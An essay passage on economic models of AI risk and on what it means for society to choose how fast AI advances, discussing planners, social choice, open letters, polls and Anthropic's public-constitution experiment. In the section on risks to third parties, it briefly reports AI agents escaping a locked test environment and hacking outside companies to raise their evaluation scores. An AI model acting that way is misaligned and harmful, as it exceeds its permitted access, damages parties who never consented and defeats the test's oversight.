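Jones doesn't claim to report what society wants. He writes that his aim is "not to provide an exact answer", which he says will depend on numbers nobody can measure precisely. He uses simple models to find out which of those numbers matter. *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model*, a post that varies his model, is even more explicit. It assumes a total utilitarian planner and a society that can decide collectively about AI, and calls the second assumption "a big if!"

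This seems a good defence. Little and Bergson gave the same one, that the economist works out what follows from value judgements somebody else supplies. Before Jones did the calculation, few people would have guessed that changing the curvature from 1 to 2 could reduce the acceptable risk from one in three to 4 per cent, and a reader can learn this without accepting either number.

A modeller can also change the assumptions after seeing the result. With logarithmic utility, Jones's planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite consumption. Jones finds this "unappealing" and takes it as support for a higher curvature. That is a sensible way to form a moral judgement, and Adler recommends something similar. But the curvature then no longer just measures how people behave, because the modeller has chosen it partly for the answers it gives.

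The defence fits Growiec and Prettner less well. They conclude that "underinvestment in AI safety and AI alignment research is colossal", which is a claim about what the world should do. They support it with another calculation, in which the planner would give up 87.5 per cent of consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction completely. The calculation assumes logarithmic utility, a discount rate of 3 per cent and 30 per cent growth.

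This result depends much less on the value of life. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption instead of eleven, the planner would still give up about 80 per cent. If AI also raises growth to only 5 per cent, the figure is 54 per cent. However, these figures are what the planner would give up for a guarantee against the risk, which nobody offers. To decide how much to spend on safety research, the planner would need to know how much each extra dollar reduces the risk.

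*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls the models of Jones and of Acemoglu and Lensman indispensable, but makes the broader objection that consumption, total utility and survival leave out much of what would make life good after AGI. For example, a planner who cared whether people still had useful work might reject a risk-free AI that made everyone rich.

### What different planners can agree on

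Some conclusions hold for a wide range of planners. If the value of life today stays fixed, greater curvature in the utility function always lowers the risk a planner will accept for a given rise in consumption. Longer lives always raise the acceptable risk, provided the planner thinks they are good. A planner who thinks extinction is worse than survival will also give up some consumption to make extinction less likely.

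Another fairly safe conclusion is that people who bear only part of the damage will go ahead too early. Acemoglu and Lensman prove this for firms that ignore some of the harm they might do to others. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly compares two players racing to build artificial general intelligence with a planner who counts the loss from ruin twice, once for each player. If a catastrophe would also harm people outside the race, a planner who cared about them would have to count the loss many more times. So planners can agree that the racers move too early but disagree about how long they should wait.

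They can also agree about some particular risks. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, think it is impossible in practice to give AI systems a complete account of what is best for society, but possible to find a partial ordering, which ranks some options and leaves others unranked. In the original example, Ana, Ben and Cy differ only in curvature. For a tenfold rise in consumption, all three would accept a 5 per cent risk and reject a 30 per cent risk. They disagree about risks between 7.6 and 27.7 per cent.

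Even the agreement about 5 per cent depends on all three valuing a year of life at six years' consumption. A fourth person with Ben's curvature who valued a year of life at 100 years' consumption would accept a risk of at most 0.9 per cent.

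## What it means to say society should choose about AI

A planner in an economic model makes a decision and carries it out. People who build AI or want to restrict it often talk as if society could do the same. In January 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told the Financial Times in Davos that more was at stake than companies or products, including the question of "where we want to go as a society".

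Lemieux replied the following month in a post for Econlib. He wrote that a society can't go where it wants because it has "no brain and no legs". He thought it made sense to say that a society goes where it wants only when many people walk to the same place because each wants to go there. (Lemieux dates the interview to January 2026, but Ukrainska Pravda's *AI leaders reopen debate on risks of new technologies and Stargate project* (2025) and Firstpost's *How Donald Trump's Stargate project has divided AI leaders over safety* (2025) covered the Financial Times report on 27 January 2025.)

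Lemieux added that nobody can combine people's preferences coherently without being dictatorial, which he explained as ignoring some individuals' preferences. This is much broader than Arrow's definition of a dictator. If losing a vote counts as being ignored, only unanimous decisions are acceptable. Lemieux reaches that conclusion, arguing that a non-authoritarian society can rest only on rules everyone has agreed to and on voluntary private contracts.

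Lemieux expected people to answer that "we as a society" is just a way of speaking. He allowed that this might be true of Hassabis, but he thought such phrases often express beliefs or lead to them. He pointed to eugenicists and to Hitler, who described society as a body with diseases. These examples show the danger of taking the metaphor literally, but not that Hassabis did so.

### Four readings

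Since then, many more people have made public statements about who should decide how fast AI advances. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, released its Statement on Superintelligence. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named some of the early signatories.

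A letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July 2026. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if this ever became necessary, but weren't asking anyone to slow down yet. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and cooperating internationally. By contrast, President Trump vowed later that month never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press.

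People who say that society should choose about AI can mean at least four things:

- Society already prefers one course. Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The quotation comes from the institute's press release, Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026).
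- A fair procedure should decide. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, quotes Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who wants democratic processes, not individual labs, to set the pace.
- The speaker thinks one course is right. On 4 September 2026 a group of state lawmakers wrote in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) that coordinated pacing was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.
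- A few firms should not decide for everyone. In February 2025 Hassabis said that AI was too important to leave to one set of people, according to Axios' *Google's Hassabis warns of AI race's hazards* (2025).

One statement often contains several of these claims. The Statement on Superintelligence, for example, says which course is right and adds a condition about the public. Other uses of "society" don't involve a choice. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that it might be necessary to pace AI to give society time to "harden" around new capabilities (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). He meant that people and institutions need time to strengthen their defences, which they can do without a shared preference.

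### What Lemieux's criticism defeats

Lemieux's criticism works best against the claim that society already has a preference. Ana, Ben and Cy each have a different favourite, so a politician who tells them that society wants delay is describing only Ben's preference. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, said that nobody building AI had asked humanity whether this was acceptable, then added, "We did – and they think it's unacceptable". But the institute had polled Americans, who are about 4 per cent of humanity, and not all of them agreed.

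The criticism is much weaker against the claim that a fair procedure should decide. If an elected parliament votes for delay, "we chose delay" can mean that parliament voted for it under rules that most people accept. Cy might say that the parliament is coercing him, but he couldn't say the sentence is meaningless. Lemieux's demand for unanimity is a value judgement, as Buchanan's was, and it doesn't depend on whether society has a brain.

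Lemieux also claims that people with an opinion about where "we" should go never think society should go where they don't want to go. This is often true, but a person can want a ban and still think the country should follow a vote against it. People can also support a procedure without knowing which outcome they want. Dean Ball of OpenAI signed the July letter although he didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary.

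When speakers are giving their own opinion, as Lemieux says, that doesn't make the opinion wrong. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in response to the letter that if experts disagreed this much about whether a bridge was safe, the authorities would close it immediately. One could answer that people would lose far less by closing a bridge than by stopping AI, or that the experts who expect disaster are mistaken, but saying that society has no preferences about bridges would not answer his argument.

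The objection to letting a few firms decide doesn't depend on a social preference either. Ben can deny that Ana's company has the right to decide for him without claiming that he and Cy agree on anything. Lemieux has some reason to sympathise with this objection, because if nobody can speak for society, the head of an AI company can't either.

This is also the most natural way to understand Hassabis, who was contrasting the future of humanity with the interests of companies. He told Axios that international cooperation would have to include governments, companies, academics and civil society. Before the next Davos meeting, in January 2026, he said that "all parts of society" needed to debate AI and that Davos was "a pretty efficient way" to do it, according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. He was less convincing about how to include everyone,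 because most parts of society don't go to Davos.

People also use the objection to argue against restrictions. In January 2025 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that obstacles to sharing AI models openly would lead to "regulatory capture by a few players", as Ukrainska Pravda reported. So people can agree that a few firms shouldn't control AI and still disagree about whether governments should restrict it.

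### Risks to people who didn't agree

If society can't choose, Lemieux would leave the matter to individuals and their contracts. But even if the investors, employees and customers of Ana's company all agree to the release of a dangerous AI, it can endanger Ben and Cy, who have no contract with the company. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to improve their scores in an evaluation. Neither company had agreed to take part in the test, and Axios reports that the incident alarmed even Altman.

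By Lemieux's own standard, a risky release needs as much justification as a ban, because it exposes Cy to a danger he doesn't accept, just as a ban prevents Ana from doing something she wants to do. Whether Ana needs Cy's permission or Cy has to pay Ana to stop depends on what rights they start with, as in the case of Ben's factory and the river. Lemieux suggests that all individuals want to be free to go where they want. This shared wish doesn't settle what limits that freedom should have, which he recognises is the main question of political philosophy.

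Courts can make companies pay for the harm they do, which gives companies a reason to be careful without anyone asking what society wants. This works less well for very large risks, because owners can't lose more than their company is worth, and no court would be left if a catastrophe killed everyone. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion could earn $5 billion from a release that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $20 billion, four times the gain. But the owners' expected loss is only $1 billion, so they have a financial reason to go ahead.

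Individual choices can even produce a result that none of the people choosing wanted. The July letter says that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone. A standard model of this situation gives two labs the following payoffs, with Lab A's first:

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Lab A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each lab does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 each. Both would prefer to slow down together and get 3 each. An agreement to do so would be a voluntary contract, the kind Lemieux approves of, and the state lawmakers urged the labs to make one immediately. But the table shows only the labs' payoffs, and the agreement would affect other people too. A patient waiting for a medicine that AI might discover could lose from it, and a person who fears a catastrophe could gain,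 though neither would have taken part in it. It is also odd for elected lawmakers to ask the labs to settle the pace among themselves if the objection was that a few firms shouldn't decide for everyone.

Critics of a government slowdown can reply that governments impose risks too. If a delay postponed a cure, people who never agreed to the delay could die. Officials could use their power over AI to help favoured companies or to control the public. Amodei, who supports pacing, had warned in Davos that governments could use AI to create regimes like the one in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. According to thezvi, who supports the July letter, some of its opponents reacted to even this preparatory step with talk of "international tyranny".

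This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that government action is safe because it is collective. Both sides would still impose something on people who object, so they have to compare the impositions. Voters can remove a government that delays too long, but they can't reverse an extinction. But an international body that could stop AI research everywhere might be very hard to remove, and someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely could reasonably worry more about that body. The two sides disagree about how large the risks are and how much each one matters, and neither question depends on whether society has preferences.

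### Who counts, and how

If the public should have a say, someone has to design a way to ask it. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) identifies three decisions that come before any result: whose views count (standing), how to measure those views, and how to combine them. The paper is about AI systems designed to act on society's ethical views, but Baum notes that the same decisions arise in all social choice.

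Who has standing, how their views are measured and how those views are combined can each change the result for Ana, Ben and Cy. If we add up their utilities, release comes first. If Ana loses her standing because she works for an AI company, the totals for Ben and Cy are 6 for release, 8 for delay and 10 for a ban, so the ban wins. A pollster who asks all three for their favourite policy gets one vote for each policy. A researcher who watches their behaviour instead might see Cy using AI every day and conclude that he supports release, which would give release a majority. If we keep all three people and their original utilities but rank policies by the lowest utility anyone gets, delay comes first.

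Standing, meaning whose preferences count, raises the largest questions. About a quarter of the world's population is under 15, and most elections exclude them. Future generations could far outnumber the people alive now, but they can't vote, so somebody has to speak for them. Baum also considers whether animals and AI systems should have standing. If a sufficiently advanced AI had a vote, its owner could make a million copies and outvote a city. Baum compares denying AI systems a vote for that reason to apartheid South Africa, where a white minority disenfranchised the black majority to keep control.

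The July letter raises a more immediate problem about whose preferences count. It speaks of "society at large" but asks the US government to act. Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough at first, since many other countries would follow. That may be the most practical way to start, but people in those other countries would have had no say in the agreement.

Measurement is difficult because people don't have one consistent set of views. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A self-driving car that learned from her driving would go fast, while one based on her views about how people should drive would save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future, in which annual rates ranged from −6 per cent to infinity. A negative rate means people care more about next year than about this one, and an infinite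 rate means they don't care about the future at all.

One proposed solution is to work out what people would want if they knew more and thought more carefully. Baum doubts that this always improves their views. The philosopher David Benatar thought carefully about procreation and concluded that it is wrong, which implies that humanity should die out. Anyone who extrapolates people's views also has to decide how long to imagine them reflecting, and whether they do so alone or in groups.

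Baum thinks that designers can't use social choice to avoid making ethical decisions, because the procedure needs some of those decisions made before it can begin. For example, women in the United States got the vote because men voted to give it to them. This doesn't rule out a weaker argument for social choice, that asking people can reduce how much designers impose their own views. That benefit is modest but worth having. A company that asks a thousand people about its rules still has to write the questions, but it may find out that it was wrong about what they wanted.

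### Is combining views a moral choice?

Kevin Baum (not Seth Baum) and Slavkovik (2025) extend this argument in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They argue that combining people's views still requires moral reasoning, but moves it into the choice of a rule, where it may be harder to see.

In their example, a system must decide whether to remove a famous Vietnam War photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. Removing it has one point in its favour (protecting children) and one against (losing a historical document). Keeping it has two points in its favour (its historical importance and its public domain status) and one against (the child's nudity). If two favourable points are enough to make an option acceptable, the system should keep the photograph. If any unfavourable point rules an option out, neither option is acceptable. The same judgements about the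 photograph therefore lead to different results depending on the rule for combining them.

Baum and Slavkovik present their view as opposed to a 2024 position paper by Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, which argues that social choice should guide how developers use human feedback. Many developers train AI systems by asking people which of two answers they prefer and rewarding the system for answers like the preferred ones. People disagree, so the training has to combine their preferences somehow, even if nobody has consciously chosen a rule. Conitzer and colleagues think developers should choose the rule deliberately, using what social choice theorists have learned about the properties of different rules.

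One such property is independence of clones, which means that adding a near-copy of an option shouldn't change whether that option or one of its rivals wins. Suppose that 100 people vote, the policy with the most votes wins, and delay beats release by 60 votes to 40. If the organisers replace delay with a one-year delay and a two-year delay, and its supporters split evenly, release wins with 40 votes to 30 for each delay, even though nobody has become keener on release. Another property is strategy-proofness, which means that nobody can get a better result by misreporting their preferences.

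The two sides seem closer than Baum and Slavkovik suggest. A developer who learns that a rule is vulnerable to clones has a good reason to avoid it, and Conitzer and colleagues offer this kind of help. But the developer can't use theory to decide whether children should count, or whether everyone's view should have the same weight. Baum and Slavkovik accept that developers will combine people's views, but want them to state their assumptions, let others challenge those assumptions and remain willing to change them.

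They also ask which decisions a group should make at all. If someone wants her own phone to block nude pictures, a vote among all users would override her for no good reason. Lemieux would presumably agree. This argument doesn't extend to an AI that could endanger people who never use it, so one can leave most uses of AI to individuals and still want a collective decision about the most dangerous systems.

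### Whether to build it

Most attempts to involve the public focus on how an AI system should behave. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) starts with an earlier decision, whether anyone should build the system at all. It then lists later decisions people could have a say in, such as what data to collect, who should label it, which kind of model to use and what to train it to do. Its "stakeholders" include everyone the system affects, which will often mean the general public.

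Few members of the public can judge a model's technical design, but they may care about its energy use or whether anyone can explain its decisions. Bachmann and colleagues suggest that people could discuss such questions with experts, or that campaign groups and regulators could represent the public. Different groups might also deserve different weights at different stages. They want these weights to be decided democratically, perhaps by a council that takes expert advice.

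The council would need members and a voting rule of its own, so in practice the process has to start from an institution that already has some authority, such as a parliament. "Society chose" therefore always refers to a choice under rules that people mostly inherited. The result can still be worth something, since parliaments elected under unfair rules have sometimes made the rules fairer.

Bachmann and colleagues propose a framework for comparing procedures but don't test any. A real procedure would also have to finish before the technology arrived. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If a council spends three years discussing whether to allow a system, a company that releases it after one year has made the decision in the council's place.

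The July letter is mainly about this problem. Its signatories say that the world lacks the tools to pace AI deliberately. Even if Ana and Cy agreed with Ben, the three of them couldn't have a delay while a lab in another country was free to go ahead. Building the means to verify and enforce a delay would let people choose one without committing them to it. Wolfe adds that voters and politicians can't make a democratic decision without knowing what the labs are doing.

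### A constitution from a thousand Americans

*Collective Constitutional AI* describes the best-known experiment in asking the public. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 American adults to help write a "constitution", a list of principles that an AI model uses to judge its own answers. Anthropic trains its Claude models partly with such a list. The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

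Polis sorted the participants into two groups that tended to vote differently, and the researchers favoured statements with support in both. They scored each statement by multiplying the share of one group that agreed with it by the share of the other. A statement that 60 per cent of each group supports scores 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A statement supported by 90 per cent of one group and 30 per cent of the other scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, although the average of the two shares is also 60 per cent. The researchers then rewrote the successful statements as principles and trained a model on them.

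About half the ideas in the public's constitution matched those in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the one trained on Anthropic's on a test covering nine social categories, and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. This suggests that a company can use public input without making its model worse, at least on those tests.

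Anthropic's experiment is weaker evidence that the public can choose about AI. Anthropic decided to ask only Americans, removed unsuitable statements and picked the scoring rule. That rule suits a search for principles that most people can accept, but it drops the questions that divide them, which probably include whether to release, delay or ban a powerful technology. Participants also could not decide whether Anthropic should build the model.

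In March 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the experiment to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave and changed some of its rules in response. Each company kept the power to decide which suggestions to adopt. Bachmann and colleagues describe a framework that ranks democratic involvement from minimal consultation to substantive control, and both exercises are much closer to consultation.

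### Majorities that depend on the question

Polls reach more people at less cost, and pollsters can ask directly about slowing or banning AI. One of Lemieux's readers on Econlib suggested replacing claims about what a country wants with the percentage of people who gave a particular answer in a named poll. This is clearly better because a reader can then look up the question.

Hardin reports that in a Future of Life Institute poll, 5 per cent of Americans supported the status quo, 73 per cent supported robust regulation and 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. A comment under plex's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025), a forum post, describes the status quo option more fully as "fast, unregulated development". Many people who are fairly content with how AI is developing might not choose an option described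 that way.

Tegmark's 95 per cent seems to be everyone who didn't support this option, including anyone who was unsure. At least 31 per cent of the sample neither supported the option nor said that superintelligence should wait. The 64 per cent who said it should wait are therefore better evidence for the institute's position, and they are still a clear majority. But they include people who expect proof of safety within a few years and people who think it will never come, and these two groups may want very different laws.

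Other polls show similar differences. In a January 2025 YouGov poll of British adults for ControlAI, a group that campaigns for restrictions on AI, 87 per cent supported a law requiring developers to prove that their systems are safe before release, while 60 per cent supported a ban on developing smarter-than-human AI, according to TIME. In a Gallup survey of Americans from the same year, about four in five wanted to keep AI safety rules even if this slowed development, and a similar share said it was important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Someone could hold both views, but a politician could quote either one as what Americans want.

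Results can vary like this even when everyone has a consistent ranking. In a group of 100 people, for example, 40 might rank release first, then delay, then a ban. Another 35 might rank delay first, then a ban, then release, and the other 25 might rank a ban first, then delay, then release.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Which of the three policies do you prefer? | Release, with 40% |
| Would you prefer a ban or release? | A ban, with 60% |
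| Would you prefer a ban or delay? | Delay, with 75% |
| Would you prefer release or delay? | Delay, with 60% |

Delay beats each of the other two policies in head-to-head votes, but it comes second when people can name only their favourite. A question such as "Do you support a ban?" is even less reliable, because 60 per cent will say yes if they assume the alternative is immediate release, but only 25 per cent will if they assume it is a delay. A pollster could avoid most of these problems by describing all the options and asking people to rank them.

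People may also know little about the subject when they answer, and discussion can change which option wins, as it did on eight of the thirteen issues in List and colleagues' deliberative polls. A poll taken the day after a hacking incident might give a different result from one taken a month earlier. Open letters are an even poorer guide to a group's views, since only supporters sign them. According to a count that thezvi quotes, the signatories of the July letter included 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of the staff counted at Google and DeepMind. Some staff who didn't sign may have agreed with the letter.

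These details would matter if a government adopted the Statement on Superintelligence as law. The statement requires "strong public buy-in" before the prohibition is lifted, but it doesn't specify which public, what question to ask or how large a majority is enough. A company that wanted to go ahead might cite a poll in which 55 per cent of Americans preferred release to a permanent ban. Its opponents could ask the same people to choose between release and a two-year delay, and report that most of them wanted to wait.
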